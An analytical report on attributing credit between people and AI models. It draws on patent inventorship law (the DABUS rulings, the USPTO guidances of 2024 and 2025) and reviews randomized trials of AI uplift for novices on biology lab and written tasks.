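If participants in a trial follow a model's laboratory plan and fail, their failure alone doesn't show that the plan was incomplete. The plan may have left out a necessary step, but a participant may also have contaminated a sample, had bad luck or missed a positive result. Participants' doubts don't show that the plan was incomplete either, though they are easy to count because researchers usually keep the transcripts. A participant who asks the model ten times whether a step is right and then does it as written has not changed the plan.

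Giving the same plan to other people of ordinary skill is more informative, and the plan-handover arm described later in this report does this. If several of them independently succeed by routine methods, the plan was probably complete, even if its first user failed. If they all fail at the same step, and succeed only after someone supplies a quantity or component that the plan omitted, the idea was probably incomplete.

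The remand decision shows how much depends on what counts as ordinary skill. Researchers should define it before the trial, by training and experience, so that nobody can later explain away a success by calling the participant an expert. They should also count everyone who tried. California cited the Supreme Court's ruling on Bell's telephone for the principle that one success is enough "no matter how many others fail". That rule may work for deciding whether a patent's instructions are adequate, but one success in 50 attempts indicates a very different risk from 40 in 50.

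Katz treated anything that affected whether the system worked as part of the idea, even if the patent claim did not mention it. In a trial, that standard would count almost every adjustment at the bench as a new contribution. A better test is whether a change to the plan required knowledge that was neither in the plan nor part of routine training. Replacing an expired reagent does not meet that test, but redesigning the guide RNA probably does. Evaluators also need to record which version finally worked, because people who are struggling often try alternatives that turn out to be unnecessary.

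## Inventions made with AI: the DABUS rulings and the US patent office's two guidances

All the claimants to the AZT and CRISPR patents were people. When a model may have supplied the idea, courts first have to decide whether a model can be an inventor, and almost everywhere they have said no. How much a person must contribute to an invention made with a model's help is a harder question. The US patent office has given two different answers since 2024, and the one it has abandoned is closer to what an uplift evaluator needs.

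### Thaler v. Vidal

In July 2019 Stephen Thaler, a developer of AI systems, applied for US patents on a drinks container with a fractal-shaped wall and a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. He named his system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. As Judge Stark recounted in the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Thaler said that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention and that any skilled person could have put DABUS's output into practice.

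If that account is true, DABUS passes the objective half of the AZT test, because it produced a complete idea that others needed only ordinary skill to carry out. But the patent office did not dispute the account, so the court had to accept it untested, and the ruling is not evidence of what DABUS did.

The case depended on the word "individual", which the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. The Supreme Court had held that in a statute this word means a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and Stark found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself", and requires a sworn statement that inventors believe the invention to be theirs. Thaler had submitted that statement on DABUS's behalf, and Stark declined to decide whether an AI system can believe anything. Thaler also argued that patents for AI-generated inventions would encourage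 innovation, but Stark replied that a policy argument cannot override clear text. Foley & Lardner points out that earlier decisions against Thaler had relied on the idea that only a human mind can conceive an invention, while the Federal Circuit did not discuss conception.

Stark added that the court was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, which left open the more common situation, in which a person and a model both contribute.

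### DABUS in other countries

Thaler's side filed the DABUS applications in 18 jurisdictions, according to the group behind them (The Artificial Inventor Project, 2026). Most of the rulings were only about who may be named as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office checks only the formalities. An Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor, but a larger panel of the same court reversed the decision.

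The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the court thought the outcome might have been different if he had named himself as the inventor. He then tried to do so, but the High Court refused to let him claim inventions he had previously attributed to DABUS, according to IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025). Even then, nobody examined what Thaler had contributed. A lawyer quoted by the legal news service Out-Law explained that the judge considered only whether Thaler's statement that he believed himself the inventor was "obviously defective", given the papers he had filed. Some cases are still open, such as Thaler's appeal in India, which was before the Delhi High Court in August 2026, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026).

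Tribunals in Germany, Switzerland and at the European Patent Office went further and considered what a person has to contribute. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany AI cannot be named as inventor* (2024) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed only natural persons to be named as inventors. The Artificial Inventor Project says the German ruling requires only that a person caused the invention to be made. That would be a much lower standard than conception, but this reading comes from Thaler's own side, which benefits from a low standard.

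A board of the European Patent Office reasoned similarly in February 2026. Just Patent Law (2026) quotes its reasoning that developing an invention with AI also takes some human input, so one can in principle identify people who made a "causal contribution". The board still dismissed Thaler's appeal. He had named himself as inventor but attached an addendum, and CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* explains that the office requires a designation that clearly and unambiguously identifies a human being. The office does not check whether that person devised the invention.

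The Swiss Federal Administrative Court came closest to judging who had contributed what. In June 2025 it refused to register DABUS as the inventor of the container but accepted Thaler. Its *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) defines an inventor as someone who contributes substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognizes the result as a patentable invention and applies for the patent. Owning the system is not enough, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled on inventor designation for AI-generated patent invention*. The law firm Lenz & Staehelin, in *AI cannot be an inventor*, reads the decision to mean that it was enough for Thaler to recognize the output as a technical solution.

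So Thaler counts as the inventor of the container in Switzerland, although he told the American authorities that he had contributed nothing to its conception. Both positions can be correct, because the Swiss court credited him for recognizing a good result, while American law credits whoever had the idea. Evaluators who credit "the human" or "the model" should likewise state which kind of contribution they counted.

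### The Pannu conditions

When several people work on one invention, American courts decide who is a joint inventor with a test from *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.*, a 1998 Federal Circuit decision. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) (the USPTO is the US patent office) sets out its conditions. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the "conception or reduction to practice" of the invention;
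2. make a contribution whose quality is not insignificant compared with the invention as a whole;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one of these is not an inventor. The condition about well-known concepts is much like an internet-search baseline in an uplift trial, because both exclude credit for what people could easily have looked up. Joint inventors do not have to work together, work at the same time or contribute equally.

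The words "or reduction to practice" are hard to reconcile with the AZT ruling, in which the court gave the NIH scientists no credit for that work on five of the six patents.

In 2024 the patent office explained that the Pannu court had taken the wording from an earlier decision about simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, and that it covers only cases of that kind, such as the gene for erythropoietin. This explanation is convincing because it traces the phrase to its source and makes Pannu consistent with the AZT ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving the phrase out of its summary of the test.

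### February 2024: the model as an unnamed colleague

The patent office wrote its first guidance under an order from President Biden. The office accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor. The system still could not be named as an inventor, but the office assessed the person's contribution as if the model were a human collaborator. Someone working alone with a model had to satisfy the Pannu conditions for every claim in the patent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the office could then grant a patent even if the model had contributed enough to make a human a co-inventor.

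The office said that recognizing a problem is not enough to make someone an inventor. It cited a dispute about a dog harness, in which Verhoef had seen the need to connect the harness's cord to the dog's toes but someone else had proposed how to do it, so Verhoef was not the sole inventor. By the same reasoning, a person who only presents a problem to a model may not be an inventor of the solution it returns. A prompt can still be a significant contribution if the person writes it with a specific problem in mind to draw out a particular solution. The office did not draw a clear line between these two cases. A reasonable test is whether the prompt already contains part of the answer, such as a mechanism or a material, or only describes what a good answer would achieve.

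Testing a model's output does not make someone an inventor either. Seeing that the output is useful does not necessarily make them one, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to anyone of ordinary skill. This is stricter than the Swiss ruling. A person may qualify by significantly changing the output, or by running an experiment that completes an unfinished idea.

People who design, build or train a model for a specific problem may also be inventors of what it produces. The patent office relied on a case about a cancer treatment that uses antibodies to block a protein called PD-1. Two scientists were joint inventors of the treatment, even though they had not thought of it, because they had discovered that human tumors carry a second protein, PD-L1, which binds to PD-1 and weakens the immune response. Owning or overseeing a model does not by itself make someone an inventor.

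### November 2025: the model as a laboratory instrument

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this. The office now reasons that the Pannu conditions decide which of several people are joint inventors, so they don't apply when one person works with a model. It treats models as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, that may "provide services and generate ideas". It asks only whether the person conceived the invention under the ordinary test from the AZT case. If several people used the model together, the Pannu conditions still apply among them. The office quotes those conditions with the words "or reduction to practice" and no longer explains them.

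The office cites a nineteenth-century Supreme Court decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph to support the view that outside help does not matter. Morse was still the inventor even though he got information from books and experts. But he combined that information into a telegraph himself. If an expert had handed him the complete design, the expert would have been the inventor. A model can supply either information or a complete design, and calling it an instrument does not settle which it supplied. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticizes the 2025 guidance as arguably less clear than the old one when a model supplies some or all of the core idea.

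Commentators quoted by the Congressional Research Service welcomed the new guidance as simpler and friendlier to patents on AI-assisted work, but it could be stricter for a person working alone. Under the 2024 guidance, a significant contribution was enough, so someone who supplied half of an idea and got the other half from a model could qualify as an inventor. Now that person must have conceived the whole invention. The guidance doesn't specify whether someone who learned half of the idea from a model can count as having conceived all of it.

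### One example under both guidances

Suppose a chemist asks a model for a coating that keeps ice off drone propellers. The model returns a recipe with the ingredients, their proportions and the curing temperature. The chemist follows it using routine methods, and the coating works the first time.

Under the 2024 guidance, the chemist is probably not an inventor. Asking for an ice-proof coating only states a goal, and making and testing the coating is only reduction to practice. The exception for simultaneous conception does not apply, because the recipe was complete before the test, as the AZT draft was. The model cannot be named as an inventor, so the invention would have no inventor, and the applicant would have to cancel or amend the claim. The result could be different if the chemist's prompt had specified a new way of repelling water and asked the model to find ingredients for it, or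 if the first batch had cracked and the chemist had worked out that it needed a different binder.

Under the 2025 guidance, the better answer is that the chemist did not conceive the coating, because conception is the *formation* of an idea in the inventor's mind and the chemist received this idea already formed. The guidance could also support the opposite answer if the model is like a reference book, because the chemist knew every feature of the coating from the recipe before starting work and needed only ordinary skill to make it. But by that reasoning, anyone who read the model's output first could claim to have conceived the coating, and the 2024 guidance cites a 2010 case in which understanding an invention derived from someone else did not amount to conception.

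An examiner might never reach this question, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. It made the same presumption in 2024, but also told examiners to look carefully for evidence to the contrary and reminded them that they could ask applicants for information. Neither guidance binds the courts, so a judge could apply a different standard if someone challenged the patent.

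### Fortress Iron and patents without a human inventor

A dispute about deck railings has made such challenges more threatening. Fortress Iron owned two patents on a railing made of vertical cables, which two of its employees had designed with two employees of a Chinese company that handled quality control. The patents did not name the Chinese company's employees as inventors, an omission that emerged after Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in 2021. Fortress added one of them but could not find the other, Hua-Ping Huang.

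US law allows a court to correct a patent that names the wrong inventors if everyone concerned gets notice and a chance to be heard. Huang could be given neither, so on April 2, 2026, the Federal Circuit held that the patents could not be corrected and were therefore invalid, as IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* reports. Judge Lourie, who had written the partial dissent in the AZT case, rejected the argument that naming one true inventor is enough.

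Fortress Iron asked the court to reconsider in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objecting that a co-inventor could now destroy a patent by refusing to be named, even after giving up all rights in it. Since the ruling, its lawyers had also found Huang and asked the patent office to add his name.

*Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a hypothetical patent that names human inventors, followed by a lawsuit in which the evidence shows that a model conceived the whole invention. Fortress might have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, but the hypothetical patent would apparently be lost, because a model cannot legally be an inventor. An anonymous commenter on IPWatchdog's report went further and argued that a patent cannot be saved unless every claim can be traced entirely to humans.

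Crowell & Moring's argument is the stronger of the two. A patent needs an inventor, and if no person conceived the invention, there is no correct name to list. This was probably a problem even before *Fortress Iron*, but the ruling confirms that an inventorship error nobody can correct invalidates the patent. The commenter's version is doubtful. Lourie held that a patent must list all its inventors, but the Patent Act defines inventors as individuals, so a model that supplied part of an idea is not legally a missing inventor.

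Neither *Thaler* nor *Fortress Iron* decided what happens to a patent that names a person as the inventor of a machine's idea. In April 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still treated the question as open and cited no ruling on it. The firm advises patent owners to document human contributions as they happen, and companies accused of infringement to demand evidence of how the inventors used AI. If both sides follow this advice, courts may soon examine chat transcripts much as uplift researchers already do.

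### What an evaluator can borrow

The questions in the 2024 guidance can be used almost unchanged in an uplift study. An evaluator can check whether a participant gave the model only a goal or a prompt that already contained part of the solution, and whether the participant later changed the answer significantly. If the participant ran an experiment, the evaluator can check whether it only confirmed the model's plan or supplied something the plan lacked.

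The office's point about people who build a model for a specific problem also applies to the researchers. If their prompt for the model-alone arm includes an expert's hints, the expert deserves credit for part of the score. Publishing the exact prompt lets others judge how large that part is.

Uplift evaluations should not adopt the rule that only humans can be inventors. The patent office defended the rule in 2024 by arguing that patents exist to encourage human ingenuity, which has no bearing on whether a model can give a novice a dangerous plan. In the coating example, a patent examiner applying the 2024 guidance would find no inventor, but an evaluator should record that the idea came from the model. The 2025 guidance is also a poor fit because it treats every model as an instrument. An evaluator following it could never find that the model supplied the idea, which is what developers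 most need to know.

An evaluator also does not need the requirement that an inventor have a mind. Balsters explains in *AI-assisted inventions* that the Swiss court excluded AI systems because an inventor must be conscious. Whether a model is conscious does not affect what people can do with its output. In the AZT case, the draft application was evidence of what the scientists had already thought of, but other people can copy and use a model's written plan directly. An evaluator can therefore judge whether the plan was complete without asking what, if anything, the model understood.

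Dropping the requirement that an inventor have a mind removes one safeguard. An inventor's idea must be definite and permanent, and the patent office noted in 2024 that at least one inventor must recognize and appreciate the invention, so an accidental creation that nobody notices does not count. A model may give the right plan once and a wrong one the next time, or list the right plan among 20 wrong ones. A participant who picks it out has contributed something, even though the model wrote every word of it. Evaluators can measure how much that choice matters by giving the model the same prompt many times without a participant. If nearly every answer contains the working plan, a novice can simply follow the model. If only one answer in 50 does, the plan is of little use to anyone who cannot recognize it and lacks the means to test the others.

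## Novices at the laboratory bench: a trial in which execution was the hard part

In the patent disputes, skilled scientists carried out the ideas, and the courts asked whether those ideas were complete. The trial with the disputed null result, mentioned earlier, was almost the opposite. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. Most of the methods were standard and published, but the people carrying them out had barely worked in a laboratory.

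### Goals without instructions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people recruited around Boston. About four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have access to the internet alone and 77 to have access to language models as well. Everyone worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

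The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to find their own and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, but they could try as often as they liked.

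People in the internet arm could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, but not chatbots or AI summaries in search results, which the researchers blocked. People in the other arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models available at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned anyone to an arm.

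Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues publicly registered its main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. They also registered their statistical plan before learning which participants were in which arm, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know this either.

### Four people against five

Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

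The table combines the rounded success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios that Hong and colleagues calculated.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
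| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The best evidence that models helped is for growing cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 with models succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without. That difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is one of a dozen comparisons between the arms, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

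Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model arm had the higher completion rate on 21. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the same people are counted several times.

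The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on its main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. Given the rate they saw in the internet arm, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### More use, no more success

Participants in the model arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Neither the amount of text nor the number of images predicted who would succeed at growing cells.

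Hong and colleagues suggest that using a model well takes skill that four hours of training did not give. That may be right, but the lack of a link between how much participants used the model and whether they succeeded is weak evidence for it. Participants chose how much to ask, and people who are stuck probably ask more, which would hide any benefit. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning did predict success, and a score one standard deviation higher went with nearly double the odds of growing the cells.

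Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, those with models came to see the models as less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

The AZT test assumes a worker of ordinary skill, so a novice's failure to carry out an idea is not evidence against the idea. Almost no one in Active Site's laboratory was close to the skill level used in the CRISPR dispute, that of a practicing PhD scientist.

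Most of the tasks didn't require anyone to conceive anything either, because written methods for growing cells were available to both arms. The models could help participants find and understand these methods, but explaining the state of the art earns no credit under the third Pannu condition. So the trial mostly tested reduction to practice by people without ordinary skill. A person can read that cells should look healthy and still not recognize healthy cells under a microscope, and Hong and colleagues think video may teach this kind of judgment better than text.

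A model could therefore have given a flawless plan to every participant who used it and still produced no uplift. Those participants might have lacked the manual skill to follow the plan, or participants in the internet arm might have found an equally good one online. Researchers also cannot add a model-alone arm at the bench, as they can with written tasks like those in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

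### The task in which the plan was wrong

Assembling DNA was different because participants had to plan for the particular materials they were given. They had to choose the right pieces from the set and a suitable way to join them, and the answer was unlikely to be on any website.

Many people failed this task because their plans could not have worked, although at first it too looked like a failure of execution. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, Hong and colleagues counted 56 as having requested the right ones, yet only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues then read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong joining method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them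 (41 percent) succeeded.

By this count, 31 of the 48 people who failed had a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed, so execution was a serious obstacle, though a less common one than a bad plan.

The 41 percent may overstate what novices can do with a good plan, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. These figures also cover only the model arm, so they can't show whether people in the internet arm, who succeeded about as often, planned any better.

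The models were at least partly responsible for the bad plans, because they often recommended the wrong DNA or materials. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so some of the earlier models might have given a skilled user the right plan. This makes little difference to the risk from novices, who cannot use a plan that only an expert's prompt would elicit, but it matters a great deal for attribution, because the expert would deserve part of the credit.

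### What the result showed about risk in 2025

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts for completing the core tasks were 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

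The trial is good evidence against the 15-percentage-point gain the forecasts implied. The confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from about 10 points in favor of the internet arm to 7 points in favor of the model arm. The trial is weaker evidence against a large relative gain, because a rise from 12 to 27 percent is a 2.25-fold increase, which lies inside the confidence interval for the ratio. A relative gain matters if many people might try, because doubling a small success rate doubles the number who succeed. The result therefore showed that a typical novice with a mid-2025 model would probably fail, but it did not show that the models left the number of capable novices unchanged.

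The forecasters changed their minds only a little. Parry and colleagues had also asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after the results. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

This caution was reasonable. The researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately, so a real attempt would be harder in those respects. But someone determined could spend longer than eight weeks or get help from others. The trial gives no direct evidence about experts or teams.

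The trial also gives some support to people who doubt that inexperience is much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn against relying on inexperience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Still, only nine of the 153 participants managed all three core tasks, so learning one such skill is much easier than combining several.

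### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller experiment, which appeared two months before Active Site's results, also distinguished knowledge from skill. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) use "real uplift" to mean an improvement in what an untrained person can do, rather than what they can describe. They gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience about three days to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

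On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the work. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Chemical analysis then detected the protein in samples from three people in the model group and two in the other group. Even the largest gap, on the first attempt, is weak evidence. If the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about one time in four.

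Attribution is harder still because an expert stepped in when participants were stuck, sometimes to help them write another prompt. A success in either group could therefore be partly due to the expert. The researchers accept that this help makes the success rates unreliable, and they present the experiment as a pilot.

### Describing behavior or testing a hypothesis

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from their pilot that uplift studies in general should give up formal hypothesis testing, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record in detail where participants go wrong and how they respond to the model instead.

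The researchers observed two problems that a success rate would not have revealed. In early preparations, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. That problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1 and text, but volunteers then complained that the long answers slowed them down.

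The argument against testing is less convincing. Trials assign people at random because people differ, and the usual remedy for large differences is a larger trial. The researchers suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the model group should include about 100 people, so as to observe successes that happen about 1 percent of the time. They don't explain why the two percentages should be linked, and with a 1 percent success rate, a group of 100 would still have no successes more than a third of the time.

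They also write that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a developer must either release a model or hold it back, and several developers have tied that decision to uplift thresholds. Pre-registration is valuable here because it stops researchers from choosing the most striking result afterwards. Without it, Hong and colleagues could have led with the cell-growing result among regular attenders. In the pilot, the gap was two people when counting only first attempts and one when counting confirmed protein.

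The records of what people did were more useful for attribution than the registered outcome. Comparing four successes with five could not show whether planning or execution had failed, but the notebooks could. Hong and colleagues' step-by-step count had missed the problem because it gave people credit for requesting the right materials even if they also requested the wrong ones. A good trial needs a main comparison fixed in advance and records detailed enough to correct mistakes of this kind.

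It would also help to let everyone attempt each stage, even after failing an earlier one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend in their pilot study. In Active Site's trial, participants could try to produce the virus only after they had succeeded in growing cells, so many never reached that task.

### Newer models and the same hands

The trial measured models that are now more than a year old. Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote for METR that the work took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check the results of faster tests. Active Site plans to repeat its study, but no results with 2026 models appear to be public yet. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected that 7 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks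 in a 2026 repeat.

Rodriguez and colleagues found consequential mistakes in the models' advice in the transcripts, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Novices often need help working out why an experiment failed, and reading such data is part of that, but the benchmark tests models without a novice.

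A rough calculation suggests that better plans alone might have roughly doubled the success rate. If all 60 people in the model arm who requested materials for assembling DNA had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who planned badly may also have been clumsier at the bench.

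## Novices at the screen: a study in which the model alone often did better

A study of written problems can include a model-alone arm, which the bench trial could not. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published one in which novices solved biology problems on a computer, and they also scored several models working without a person. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

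### Fifty-seven novices and eight tests

The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, recruited two groups with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The first group was ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, who answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The second was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single long coding task.

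Without models, participants could search the internet with AI summaries turned off. With models, they could put the same question to several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and request a report from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web.

Three of the eight tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, require selecting every correct statement in a list. One wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong, so scores are low. LAB-Bench covers practical research skills such as reading figures and DNA sequences, World Class Biology has short-answer questions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions. The last two tests involve coding. One includes tasks such as programming simulated laboratory equipment, and the other, Long-Form Virology, is a multi-part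 design exercise. Participants had 90 minutes for each question on the three list tests and LAB-Bench, and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

Novices with models beat those without them on seven of the eight tests. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent without a model and just over 17 percent with one, or roughly three and a half times as high. On the eighth test, Long-Form Virology, novices with models scored 53 percent and those without scored 58 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that test, which left less for a model to add.

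Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts scored 22.2 percent. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with the 90 minutes the novices had.

### One test in numbers

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4 percent without models (H) and 41.3 percent with them (HM), while the models alone averaged 41.1 percent (M). The uplift is 30.9 points. The human's added value and the synergy are both 0.2 points. Participants would have gained 30.7 of the 30.9 points by submitting an average model's answers unchanged.

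Even the 0.2 points may overstate what the participants added. The best model must have scored at least as high as the average, and if it scored more than 0.2 points higher, the participants did worse than that model.

On other tests it clearly was. The table shows the four tests for which the paper states model-alone scores, in percent.

| Test | Without models | With models | Models alone | Human's added value |
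|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | +0.2 |
| Molecular Biology | below 25.3 | 25.3 | 49.2 | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | below 42.2 | 42.2 | 60.5 | −18.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 27.8 | 27.8 | 21.1 (best) | +6.7 |

Access to models raised the novices' score on the molecular biology test. If novices without models scored about the same on it as on the other two list tests (5 and 10 percent), the uplift was between 15 and 20 points. But novices with models still scored 24 points below the models alone.

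Experts scored 32.5 percent on this test, ahead of the assisted novices. The models alone beat the experts by almost 17 points, so the novices had access to better answers than the ones they gave. Without a model-alone arm, the study would have shown only that novices with AI still scored below experts, which might have seemed reassuring.

Only ten people took the written tests, and some participants in the study had experience in evaluating or prompting language models. The size of the loss could be quite different in another group.

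### How people lose points the model could have given them

Someone who knows no biology can still copy the model's answer, so ignorance of biology does not by itself explain a negative added value. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model in which a person who weighs both sources of evidence perfectly is at least as accurate as either source alone. To do worse than the AI model, people have to miss its best answer or fail to use it.

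In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios with one of three older models or with whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenario on their own, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. In conversations with participants, they named one in only 66 to 73 percent. Fewer than 34.5 percent of those participants' final answers included one.

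Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 points before the model gave a correct answer, and by at least another 34 afterwards. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out relevant information. Participants are less to blame for the later loss than it seems, because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and they had to choose among suggestions of which only a third were right. The control group did better than the people with models, so uplift was negative even though the models alone were almost always right.

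People also override correct answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Those with AI help were more accurate than those without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. Experienced tutors often rejected correct suggestions, while people without tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently. Skilled trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) rarely made a similar mistake. Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to adopt the AI's correct one 3.9 percent of the time, and humans and AI together mostly did better than either alone.

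Something similar may have happened in the biology study. According to Zhang and colleagues, 83 percent of participants with models tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But people may defer more readily on easy questions where the models agree, so this does not prove that checking lowered scores.

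A third possibility is that some participants stopped too early. They could end a task if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report. Scores on most tests rose as participants with models kept working, so some who stopped may have missed points. Their confidence was also a poor guide to when they were finished, because answers that participants with models called 100 percent certain were right only about 45 percent of the time.

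The study does not show how much each mistake lowered performance. Its platform logged the participants' prompts, so researchers could count how often a correct answer appeared in a conversation but not in the participant's response, as Bean and colleagues did. The published account of behavior relies mainly on a language model's labels for participants' written responses. Those labels include "LLM refusal" for 22 percent of participants in the control condition, who had no access to a language model, so the percentages warrant some caution.

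People can also raise a model's score. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Reviewers who had AI help generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the AI alone, partly because they caught most of the AI's mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimates the ability to work with AI as a separate skill, which a later section discusses.

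### Humanity's Last Exam

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, compared with 21.1 for the best model and 10.7 for the average one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful for less structured, open-ended questions.

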